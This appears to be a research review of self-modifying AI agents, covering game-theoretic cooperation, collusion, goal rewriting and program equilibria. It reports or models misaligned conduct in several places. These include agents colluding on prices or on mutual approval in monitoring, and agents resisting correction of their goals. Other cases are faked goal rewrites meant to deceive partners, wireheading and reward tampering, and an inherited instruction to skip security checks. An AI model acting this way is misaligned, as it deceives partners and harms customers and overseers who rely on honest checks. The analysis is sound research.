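# How self-modifying AI agents cooperate, trust one another and collude

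## Self-modifying agents, games between them, and what counts as collusion

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Most agents now in use are LLM agents, in which a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, picks each step, and ordinary software provides tools, a memory and a loop that keeps the system running. An agent modifies itself when it makes a lasting change to its own code, instructions, memory, weights or goals. The agent that results is the successor of the original, as is any new agent the original builds. An agent normally acts for a person or an organisation, which economists and AI researchers call its principal.

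Agents with different principals increasingly deal with each other, for instance in financial trading, and the ability to self-modify changes those dealings. An agent could modify itself to be more trustworthy, but it could also make a promise and then change into an agent that might not keep it. When agents do cooperate, people outside the arrangement may be harmed.

### What an agent can change about itself

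An LLM agent has two layers, the weights and the harness. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns input into output. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, use "harness" for what surrounds the weights: the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any task), the accumulated memory, a library of skills and the control code. They write self-modification of the harness as c_{t+1} = f(c_t, H_t), where the procedure f produces the next harness from the current harness c_t and the record H_t of tasks, responses and rewards so far. The weights do not appear in the formula because they stay frozen.

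The system in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes its own code and tools. It starts as a short Python program with one part that attempts tasks and another that edits programs, including itself. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, with better odds for high scorers. The parent writes a changed copy of itself, which is tested and added to the archive. After 100 rounds, the best versions had a median score of 0.71 at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, compared with 0.63 for a hand-designed reviewer. The starting score was zero, though Zhang and colleagues note that this was because the first version failed to answer in the required format. The median stayed at zero when they froze the editing part, so the self-editing seems to matter.

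Successors inherit faults along with improvements. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which contaminated test tasks led the same system to write itself an instruction to skip a standard web-security check. Later versions kept the instruction and produced insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on clean tests.

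An agent can also rewrite its instructions or memory without changing its code. GEPA uses past attempts to revise a section of strategy advice in the system prompt. ReasoningBank summarizes finished tasks in short notes and gives the model the most similar note when a new task arrives. Chen and colleagues ran both with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash on streams of tasks that changed over time, and by the end accuracy had risen by an average of 3.7 points with GEPA and 2.5 with ReasoningBank. Some gains did not last. Accuracy on one database rose by 7.5 points while GEPA was learning to query it, but after GEPA had moved on to two others, accuracy on the first was 2 points below where it had started. The agent's earlier record was no longer a reliable guide to its performance on that database, even though the model had not changed.

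Changing a model's weights requires a training run, which is slow. In Multi-Agent Evolve, a framework that the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes, a single model plays three roles, proposing problems, solving them and judging the solutions. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, then adjusts the model's weights. In *RSIFlow* (2026), a separate agent, whose own base weights stay fixed, decides on and coordinates updates to a working agent's components, including its weights. Retraining after every session costs too much, as Chen and colleagues point out, and fine-tuning on a handful of recent interactions tends to erode a model's general abilities.

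Agents that change their own code, their instructions and memory, or their weights all exist in 2026, but they differ in how much they cannot change. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) places self-modifying systems on a spectrum that ends in a fully self-referential agent, which can inspect and alter any aspect of itself. None of the systems above can do this. In the main experiments of Zhang and colleagues, for example, people wrote the rules for choosing parents and for scoring, and the agent could not edit them.

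The purest design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, was proposed in 2003, before all of these, and remains theoretical. It rewrites any part of its software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful by its own current standard of value. Nobody can produce useful proofs of this kind for real software. The machine's practical namesakes, such as the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, use task performance to guide their changes instead, as *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) explains.

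### Goals and the utility function

Theory about agents' goals is well ahead of practice. Theorists represent an agent's values with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent weights each outcome's number by its probability and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a delivery agent assigns 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. A route with a 50% chance of delivering on time and a 50% chance of losing the parcel is worth 5, so the agent prefers it to a route that is certain to be late.

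In this model, an agent changes its goals by replacing its rule with another. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter worked out in 2016 when an agent would do that, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the result. An agent that scores possible futures with its current utility function will leave the function alone, because futures in which it pursues something else score badly. An agent that scores each future with whatever function it would hold by then has a reason to rewrite the function so that every outcome gets the highest score. An agent that plans without accounting for its power to self-modify may change its goals because it is indifferent to whether they change. These results apply to an agent alone with its environment. Other agents react to what an agent values, which can change whether it benefits from modifying its goals.

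No current language model contains an explicit utility function that someone could edit. A model's apparent preferences come from its trained weights and the prompt. An observer can fit a utility function to the model's choices, but the model doesn't use that function to make them. Results about agents that edit their utility functions therefore apply to LLM agents only by analogy, and how good the analogy is remains an open question.

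The closest practical example is an agent that rewrites the text describing what it cares about. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 runs in which six models repeatedly revised their own prompts. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most of each model's runs, starting with the first revised prompt, and no model wrote itself a harmful goal. This is only partly reassuring, because the experiment recorded the models' stated values and did not measure their behaviour. GPT-4o kept the same vocabulary through more than a hundred revisions that a blind judge could not distinguish from the versions before them.

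Some designers protect part of the agent's text. The coding agent in *Ouroboros* (2026) may rewrite its code, prompts and "identity profile", but may not delete five core principles. One of these preserves the human operator's power to shut the agent down or roll it back.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Utility functions let us say exactly why two agents can fail to cooperate when both would gain from it. Suppose two agents, A and B, have different principals and share a slow database. Each can limit its requests (cooperate) or flood the database (defect), and must choose without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs in utility, A's first.

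| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection dominates cooperation, meaning that it is better for A whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1.

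Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. An agent that switched to cooperation while the other defected would drop from 1 to 0. Yet both agents prefer mutual cooperation. Moving there from mutual defection is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome that admits no such improvement lies on the Pareto frontier. Three of the four cells in the table are on the frontier, including the lopsided ones, since any move away from 3, 0 would leave A worse off. Mutual defection, which results when both agents play their dominant strategies, is the only cell off the frontier.

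Some decision theorists reject the dominance argument when the two players are very similar. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) observes that AI agents may often meet such opponents, for example agents based on the same chatbot. An agent in this position might reason that its opponent will probably choose as it does, so the real options are 2 points each or 1 point each. Others reply that the opponent's choice is independent of one's own, however alike the two may be, so defection still scores one point more. Programs that can read each other's code before they move can also cooperate in a single round another way, which game theorists call program equilibrium.

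The most familiar route to cooperation is repetition. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the present one, and let each agent cooperate until the other defects, then defect in every later round. If both always cooperate, each expects a total payoff of 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which equals 2/(1 − δ). An agent that defects now gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ is at least one half, so with these payoffs two agents can sustain cooperation out of self-interest alone if they expect at least an even chance of meeting again.

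The players need not cooperate, because permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. If both know which round is the last, the threat of punishment can't sustain cooperation. Nothing deters defection in the final round, so nothing deters it in the round before, and so on back to the start. The threat also works only if the agent that returns for the next round is recognisably the one that defected and still cares about the same payoffs. Both conditions can usually be assumed for human players, but an agent that can rewrite itself may satisfy neither.

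### When cooperation is collusion

Now suppose the two agents set prices for rival firms. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other firm to take its customers. The payoffs are profits, in the same order as before, and the firms compete in this market every day. Because the game repeats, both agents keep their prices high, and each firm earns 2 instead of the 1 it would earn under competition. For the agents and the firms that own them, this is a model of cooperation. But customers, who are not in the table, pay more, so the move to high prices is not a Pareto improvement once they are included.

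Something close to this may have happened in Germany, where petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Assad and co-authors found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues present this as a case study and take it as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. The evidence comes from prices, and the stations need not have exchanged any messages. Each algorithm may have learned that a rival soon matches a price cut, which makes the cut pointless.

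Collusion is cooperation among agents that benefits them or their assigned goals against the interests or rules of their principals or of third parties. The word usually has a narrower sense, implying secrecy and often a broken law. Lawyers and economists also distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Hammond and colleagues argue that these criteria fit AI agents badly, because a simple trading algorithm has no clear intent to collude, existing law may not cover it, and the line between explicit and tacit collusion blurs when agents exchange information in forms unlike human communication.

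Collusion can also harm the principal, the party the agents work for. If a company has one agent check another's work and the two settle into approving everything, the company no longer has a working check. Several methods for keeping advanced AI safe rely on agents not colluding in this way, so AI safety researchers worry about collusion well outside markets.

Defining collusion by harm is also difficult, because many legitimate deals leave somebody worse off. A supplier might lose a contract, for example, because two others pooled their bids openly and lawfully. Loss to an outsider is therefore not enough, and the definition has to say which interests deserve protection and under which rules. Competition law has mostly settled this for price-fixing, but hardly anyone has tried to do so for agents that merge their goals or rewrite each other's instructions.

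### Cooperative AI and the three failure modes

The research programme that studies these problems took its name from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a paper for a machine-learning workshop that December. The paper argued that AI research had concentrated on the intelligence of individual systems and should also work on the ability of groups to solve the problems they share. The aim was to help individuals, human or machine, improve their joint welfare, both by building agents that can cooperate and by building tools that help others cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues named four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that overcome the temptation to renege, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. In one of their examples, a self-driving car would let another into its lane, but only if the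 other could credibly promise to keep moving across. They also called for more work on mixed motives, where agents' interests partly conflict and trust becomes a problem. They acknowledged that skill at cooperation can be used to exclude outsiders and is hard to separate from skill at coercion. However, their definition takes the set of agents as given, and in the pricing case, whether cooperation between the sellers' agents improves joint welfare depends on whether that set includes the customers.

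Four years later, Hammond and colleagues turned from the capabilities to how groups of agents go wrong, and distinguished three failure modes.

- **Miscoordination**: agents with the same goal fail to act together. In one of the report's experiments, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When one had learned American driving rules and the other Indian ones, they failed in 31 of 40.
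- **Conflict**: agents with different but overlapping goals end up off the Pareto frontier, as in mutual defection. This is wider than the everyday word and covers the ruin of a common resource. In simulations of shared fisheries, pastures and pollution with the models of 2024, even the best kept the resource alive only 54% of the time.
- **Collusion**: agents cooperate where people do not want them to, as in a market.

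Greater capability should reduce miscoordination, since agents with the same goal and good communication can tell each other their plans. But conflict and collusion stem from the agents' goals, so greater capability need not reduce them, and Hammond and colleagues warn that it may make the outcome worse. Having each agent serve its principal faithfully is not enough either, because agents serving rival principals will have conflicting goals.

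The report also lists seven risk factors behind these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures (competition and training that favour bad dispositions), destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has but its members lack), and multi-agent security. According to *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 announcement of the report, most of these dynamics had not yet emerged. Seventeen months later, OpenAI's agents jointly attacked the company Hugging Face during a test.

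## Why an agent might change its own goals to deal with others

An agent that judges the future by its current utility function normally has no reason to replace that function, because a successor with other goals would do worse by that standard. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that nearly any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals for this reason. He also named some exceptions, including one that concerns other agents.

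### The argument for leaving goals alone

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proved a version of Omohundro's claim. His agent never modifies itself if its environment can neither read nor write its program and it would change itself only for a strict gain. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) removed the strict-gain condition and showed which kinds of agent the claim fails for.

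In their model, the agent's action at each step t has two parts: something it does in the world, and the utility function u_{t+1} that it will hold at the next step. The world answers with an observation. A utility function gives every history h a score between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected total

V = E[u(h_t) + γ·u(h_{t+1}) + γ²·u(h_{t+2}) + …].

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The formula doesn't specify which utility function is used for scoring, or whether the agent realises that a modified successor will choose its later actions. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ on these points.

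| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later actions to come from | Given the power to rewrite its goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the function it will hold by then | its present policy | adopts a function that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | its present function | its present policy | is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | its present function | its successor's policy | keeps its goals, and resists others who would change them |

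Suppose an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. The hedonistic agent submits the command, because every future then gets the top score and V reaches its maximum, 1/(1 − γ). Afterwards it has no reason to play chess, and in the worst case it acts only to survive and keep receiving its score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to submitting the command, because it wrongly expects to go on playing as before. The realistic agent doesn't submit the command, because it predicts that its successor would play bad chess.

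Suppose the realistic agent considers a successor that would act worse, by the agent's present standard, after at least one possible observation. Keeping its present policy would do at least as well after every observation and strictly better after that one. The choice does not change how likely each observation is, so the worse successor has a lower expected score, and an agent that maximises this score will not choose it.

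This stability is a problem if the designers gave the agent the wrong goals, because a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chessboard program to make it report false wins, because tampering changes the agent's observations but not its utility function.

The theorem also assumes that the agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) instead let the agent fall short of the best by up to ε at each decision. The worst-case loss then grows with the time step t, up to the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss could reach 0.1 at around step 23 and everything the agent could have achieved by step 67. It grows because a discounting agent gives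 little weight to a flaw in its successor that will matter only much later, and the successor can make the same mistake again. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. The loss does not grow in this way for an agent that always picks the best action according to a slightly wrong utility function. In both cases the drift is unplanned, so it does not explain why an agent would change its goals on purpose.

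### Other agents that can see the goals

One step of the proof fails when other agents can inspect the agent's goals and respond to them, because the environment the agent faces may then depend on whether it changes those goals. Everitt and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent's observations do not depend on how it modifies itself, which they call mainly a technical assumption. Hibbard's condition that the environment cannot read the agent's program has a similar effect. Without such assumptions, an agent may meet a hostile neighbour if it keeps its old goals and a friendly one if it changes them. A realistic agent that takes this into account could rewrite its utility function because its present function gives the resulting future a higher score, which is the same reason it would otherwise preserve that function.

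The agent could keep its old function and simply behave as the new one would recommend, provided others respond only to its behaviour. This does not work if they respond to its goals in order to predict what it will do later, because good behaviour today is not enough to predict that.

Omohundro gave the example of revenge. An agent could add a term to its utility function that makes it value costly retaliation, then reveal the term to a possible attacker. If the attacker believes this, it may stay away, and the agent never has to retaliate. Omohundro noted that making the revelation believable brings its own complications.

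Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, developed this exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They expect an agent to change its goals mostly when it expects the change to produce better results by its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. An agent much more powerful than everyone around it would not care how others treat it, so it would probably keep its goals.

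The simplest reason for an agent to change its own goals is to make its promises believable. Suppose an agent offers Alice a reward for treating it well. Once she has done so, giving her the reward brings the agent nothing, and if she foresees this, she will treat it badly. The agent does better if it visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking its word. The same change makes a threat believable when carrying it out would harm the agent. If everyone knows that an agent could make itself honest, it is also under pressure to do so, because declining looks like a sign of dishonesty.

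However, an agent can sometimes do better by keeping the ability to lie than by being completely honest, even if nobody believes it. Miller and colleagues describe an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroys it if it knows the castle is weak, and raids the surrounding fields if it is unsure. Suppose the defender loses 2 in a raid and 10 if the castle is destroyed. A defender that cannot lie will announce a strong castle, so its silence reveals a weak one, and its average loss is 5. A defender that everyone knows to be a liar can't convey anything, so the attacker always raids and the defender loses only 2.

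In bargaining, an agent might make itself hate any deal that gives it less than 80%. A partner with ordinary goals would probably accept the remaining 20%, but two agents that had both made this change would reach no deal. An agent could also deter blackmail by making itself hate giving in. It would have to define blackmail, and Miller and colleagues doubt that it could easily distinguish a blackmailer from a barista who withholds coffee until the customer pays. Agents might instead adopt surrogate goals, which redirect threats toward something they did not originally care about.

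A series of changes can go wrong even when each one looks worthwhile. In another example from Miller and colleagues, an agent that wants paperclips allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks, and both adopt goals that give equal weight to each. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their shared standard, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so both agree. The first agent now works against its original goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that its first rewrite should have included a clause ruling out any later change that its original utility function would score as a loss. Its partners would want to examine such a clause carefully, because their trust depends on how hard the new goals are to erase.

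### Does this refute the orthogonality thesis?

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one an agent values for its own sake. A very intelligent agent could therefore want nothing but paperclips. Miller and colleagues see a conflict with this thesis because an agent's goals come to depend on its intelligence. A more intelligent agent understands game theory better and notices more occasions when different goals would serve it well.

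Their argument is narrower than their title suggests. They accept a weak thesis, that almost every pairing of goal and intelligence can exist in some environment. They challenge only a strong thesis, that almost every pairing can exist in any given environment. Bostrom's wording does not mention environments, so the strong thesis is largely their own formulation.

Most of their examples don't refute even the strong thesis, because it concerns which agents can exist, and the examples show only that some agents would have a motive to change their goals. A highly intelligent paperclip maximiser surrounded by equally powerful agents is still possible, even if it would soon want to change its goals. It would be ruled out only if something removed the agents that don't change.

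Miller and colleagues propose that competition could lead agents to change their own goals. They imagine many agents with the same technology competing for resources they need to survive. In this scenario, falling slightly behind is fatal and nobody coordinates to ease the pressure. If an agent gains resources by devoting more of its utility function to influencing others, any agent that holds back will die. The survivors will have given up almost everything else they cared about, and they might all end up with nearly the same goals.

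This would be a counterexample to the strong thesis, but it depends on conditions that are hard to meet, and Miller and colleagues raise several doubts about it. The agents might agree to limit how much of their goals they sacrifice. The best goals for an agent might also depend on the goals other agents have. For example, if aggressive agents do well against passive ones but badly against each other, a stable population will contain both. And an agent whose first rewrite protected its original goal would probably never reduce that goal's weight to zero.

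The link between intelligence and goal change is also uncertain. A more intelligent agent may see more reasons to change its goals, but it may also be better at pretending to have changed them. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would prefer a successful pretence to a real change, since the pretence leaves it free to pursue its old goals. They also say that their cases could count as exceptions to goal preservation instead of to orthogonality. That is a weaker claim and fits the examples better, because goal preservation is a prediction about what agents would choose, and they choose differently when others can see their goals.

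### Rewriting or faking

How well others can detect pretence determines whether an agent should change its goals or only pretend to. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma between A and B again, with the same payoffs, but let B move first. An unmodified A defects whatever B does. B foresees this and defects, so each gets 1.

Before B moves, A may rewrite its utility function so that defecting on a cooperator is worth 1 to it instead of 3. A will then cooperate if B cooperates, because mutual cooperation is worth 2, and will still defect if B defects. B inspects A and cooperates only if it sees signs of the rewrite. B detects a genuine rewrite with probability p and mistakes a fake for a genuine one with probability q.

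A compares its options by its original payoffs. If it rewrites itself, it gets 2 when B notices, which happens with probability p, and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. If it fakes the rewrite, it gets 3 when B is fooled, which happens with probability q, and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. The genuine rewrite is better only if p is greater than 2q. Even if B detects most genuine rewrites, A may still do better by faking, because a successful fake gains it 2 points over mutual defection and a successful rewrite gains it only 1.

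Suppose B detects 90% of genuine rewrites, which gives A an expected payoff of 1.9 from rewriting its goals. If B also accepts 30% of fake rewrites as genuine, faking yields 1.6, so A changes its goals. If B accepts half of them, faking yields 2.0, so A keeps its goals and lies about them.

When B sees the signs, cooperating earns it 2 if the rewrite is genuine and 0 if it is fake, while defecting earns it 1 either way. B should therefore trust the signs only if at least half of the agents that show them are genuine. If a share g of agents in A's position really rewrite themselves and the rest fake it, gp must be at least (1 − g)q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, B can trust the signs as long as at least a quarter of the agents are genuine. With q = 0.5 it needs about 36%, but agents in A's position then do better by faking. Genuine rewrites disappear, B stops trusting the signs, and everyone earns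 1 again.

Even in the favourable case, some agents will fake a rewrite, though trust can survive a minority of them. If B knew that every A had rewritten itself, it would cooperate whether or not it saw the signs, and a fake would then succeed every time. With q = 0.3, the equilibrium has seven in eight A agents genuine, and B also cooperates about 23% of the time when it sees no signs. Rewriting and faking then give A the same payoff, about 1.92.

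### Visible and hidden preferences

Economists have studied a similar problem, how preferences evolve, since Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992. In these models, an individual's preferences determine its behaviour, which determines its material payoff, and preferences that earn higher payoffs become more common. The material payoff corresponds to A's original utility function, and the evolved preferences to its rewritten one. Nobody in the model needs to plan the change, so the results are also relevant to populations of agents that developers copy or discard according to how well they perform.

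Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) examined how much depends on whether others can see these preferences, using a model in which individuals meet at random. According to Wang and Wu's *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2026), they found that only efficient outcomes can survive when everyone can see everyone else's preferences, and that self-interested behaviour is robust when nobody can. An efficient outcome has the highest total material payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma above is mutual cooperation, with a total of 4. The first finding still holds when preferences are almost fully visible, and the second when they are almost fully hidden.

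Preferences work as commitments when others can see them. In a population of defectors, newcomers that recognise each other can cooperate among themselves and defect on everyone else, so they earn more than the defectors and spread. If preferences are hidden, a cooperator cannot tell other cooperators from selfish individuals, so it treats both the same, and the selfish ones also keep the gains from defecting. In the example of A and B, full visibility means p = 1 and q = 0, while hidden preferences mean p = q, because a genuine rewrite and a fake look the same.

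If a sign of trustworthiness can be faked and earns better treatment, selfish individuals gain by displaying it, which makes it less informative. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models this problem by letting the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Individuals can give up some of their payoff to become more sophisticated, which gives them some chance of deceiving a less sophisticated opponent. A successful deceiver sees the opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about the deceiver's next move. If deception fails, or if both are equally sophisticated, each sees the other's preferences.

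Heller and Mohlin find that in almost all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable. Whether an efficient outcome is stable depends on the effective cost of deception. To calculate it, they divide the cost of each higher level by its chance of deceiving an opponent at the lowest level, and take the smallest result. If opponents can punish a defector, cooperation is stable when the gain from defecting is less than this effective cost.

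In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the gain from defecting on a cooperator is 3 − 2 = 1. Suppose one higher level costs 0.6 and lets an individual deceive half the time. The effective cost is 1.2, which exceeds the gain, so cooperation is stable. If the same level allowed deception 80% of the time, the effective cost would fall to 0.75 and cooperation would no longer be stable. Mutual defection would not be stable either, because it is inefficient, so the population would have no stable state. For self-modifying agents, this suggests that a lower effective cost of deception could undermine cooperation even if nobody's goals had changed. The result assumes that equally sophisticated individuals see each other's preferences perfectly, but an agent that can rewrite its own code may be able to hide its goals even from its equals.

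### Commitments that others exploit, and the choice of partners

A visible commitment to cooperate can also hurt the agents that make it. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) study people who choose an AI to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for them. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can cooperate or defect, and opponents see which kind they face. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who get an extra benefit from mutual cooperation but cannot recognise each other. The AI does not change its own goals here, but its constraint has the same strategic role as a visible rewrite.

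With the payoffs used above and an extra benefit of 2, conditional cooperators without access to a moral AI cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. When the moral AI is available, some of them adopt it as soon as their share exceeds a quarter, and other conditional cooperators cooperate with the adopters. Selfish people keep the unconstrained AI and defect on users of the moral one. They earn more, so their numbers grow until the share of conditional cooperators falls to a quarter and nobody uses the moral AI any more.

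Imperfect commitments change where this decline stops. If opponents can identify the moral AI only 80% of the time, it is less useful and people abandon it earlier, when about 31% are still conditional cooperators. If its constraint fails 10% of the time, its users occasionally get to defect, so it stays attractive for longer and the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 24%.

The moral AI cooperates with everyone, including defectors. A's rewrite avoids this weakness because A moves second and cooperates only if B has cooperated. This suggests that agents changing their goals to win trust should prefer conditional goals to unconditional kindness. When both sides move at once, however, an agent needs some way to predict the other's move in order to cooperate conditionally.

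Letting people refuse partners can also protect cooperation. When Ao and Wu let people refuse a match after seeing the opponent's AI, in one equilibrium everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who does not. Selfish people then earn no more than conditional cooperators, and the decline stops. But in other equilibria selfish people still earn more, so the right to refuse does not guarantee that cooperation will last.

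Wang and Wu also let individuals choose their partners. Two individuals can leave their current partners for each other if both would gain. Purely selfish preferences can fail because selfish pairs may get stuck in bad outcomes such as mutual defection. Caring only about the pair's total payoff can also fail, because individuals with this preference may accept a very small share of it. When preferences are visible, two mixtures of these motives do well. One puts the total first and the individual's own payoff second. Individuals with the other, parochial preference value only interactions with their own type, and maximise the total within those interactions.

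When preferences are hidden, only the parochial type keeps its advantage. An individual of the other type may hesitate to leave a bad partner, because the replacement could be an impostor who treats it worse. A parochial individual already gets nothing from a partner of another type, so switching to an impostor would leave it no worse off. Parochial individuals therefore keep searching until they find each other, and then they cooperate fully. Preferences can support cooperation even when hidden if agents choose their partners, but the preferences most likely to last place no value on dealing with outsiders.

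## Cooperation between agents that can read each other's code

If two agents can read each other's code, each may be able to predict the other's move even when both must choose at once. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code, then cooperates or defects. The players here again receive the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

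Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. Let U₁(x, y) be the first player's payoff when it submits x and the second player submits y. The pair (x*, y*) is a program equilibrium if U₁(x*, y*) ≥ U₁(x, y*) for every program x, and the matching condition holds for the second player.

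Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in a program game. If one player submits DefectBot, which always defects, the other can do no better than to submit DefectBot too. But there are also new equilibria, because a player who switches to defection changes the code that the other program reads, and that program may defect in response. In the ordinary game, the switch leaves the other player's action unchanged.

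### CliqueBot

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the text of its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Economists described it in the 1980s, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player submits any other program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the first player earns at most 1, so the pair of CliqueBots is an equilibrium.

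CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose source code exactly matches its own. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, which has no effect on what the program does, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. A list of approved programs would help, but only with programs that somebody had thought of in advance. The problem is worse for agents that modify themselves, because even a harmless bug fix would end an agent's cooperation with its former copies unless they all made the same fix at the same moment.

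### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot bases its choice on what the opponent will do rather than how its code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if one exists, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Encoding programs as numbers turns a claim about a program's output into a claim about arithmetic.

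As long as everything PA proves is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it. It defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. One might expect both proof searches to fail, since each FairBot needs a proof that the other will cooperate and neither seems able to go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and all of them got it wrong at first.

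Write □P for the statement "PA proves P". Löb's theorem is:

**If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.**

By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that a PA proof of P would make P true, then PA can prove P. PA therefore can't prove □P → P ("if PA proves P, then P is true") for every P, because it would then prove every statement, including the false ones. This is surprising because □P → P only expresses trust in PA's proofs. The same limit on self-trust also causes the Löbian obstacle, a problem for agents that want to trust successors who reason as they do.

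The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if PA proves S, then P", or □S → P. Logicians have a standard method for building such self-referring sentences. If PA proves S, it also proves □S → P. It also proves □S, the statement that S is provable, and from these two it proves P. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → □P. Combining this with the assumption □P → P gives □S → P, which is equivalent to S. PA therefore proves S, so it also proves □S, and therefore P.

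To apply the theorem to two FairBots, let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The second FairBot cooperates if PA proves A, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. If PA proves both, then both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
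5. PA can check all of this from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. Their source code does not need to match, so FairBots written in different programming languages can cooperate, as can some that use different axioms.

Mutual defection would also have been consistent with the FairBots' code, but they cooperate because they look for proofs of cooperation. A program called CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") instead looks for a proof that its opponent will defect. The same argument with the actions swapped shows that two CupodBots defect against each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) confirms this result. Two CupodBots therefore do worse than two FairBots, even though CupodBot cooperates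 by default and FairBot requires proof.

### PrudentBot

FairBot earns 2 against CooperateBot, though it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and designed PrudentBot to fix it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them.

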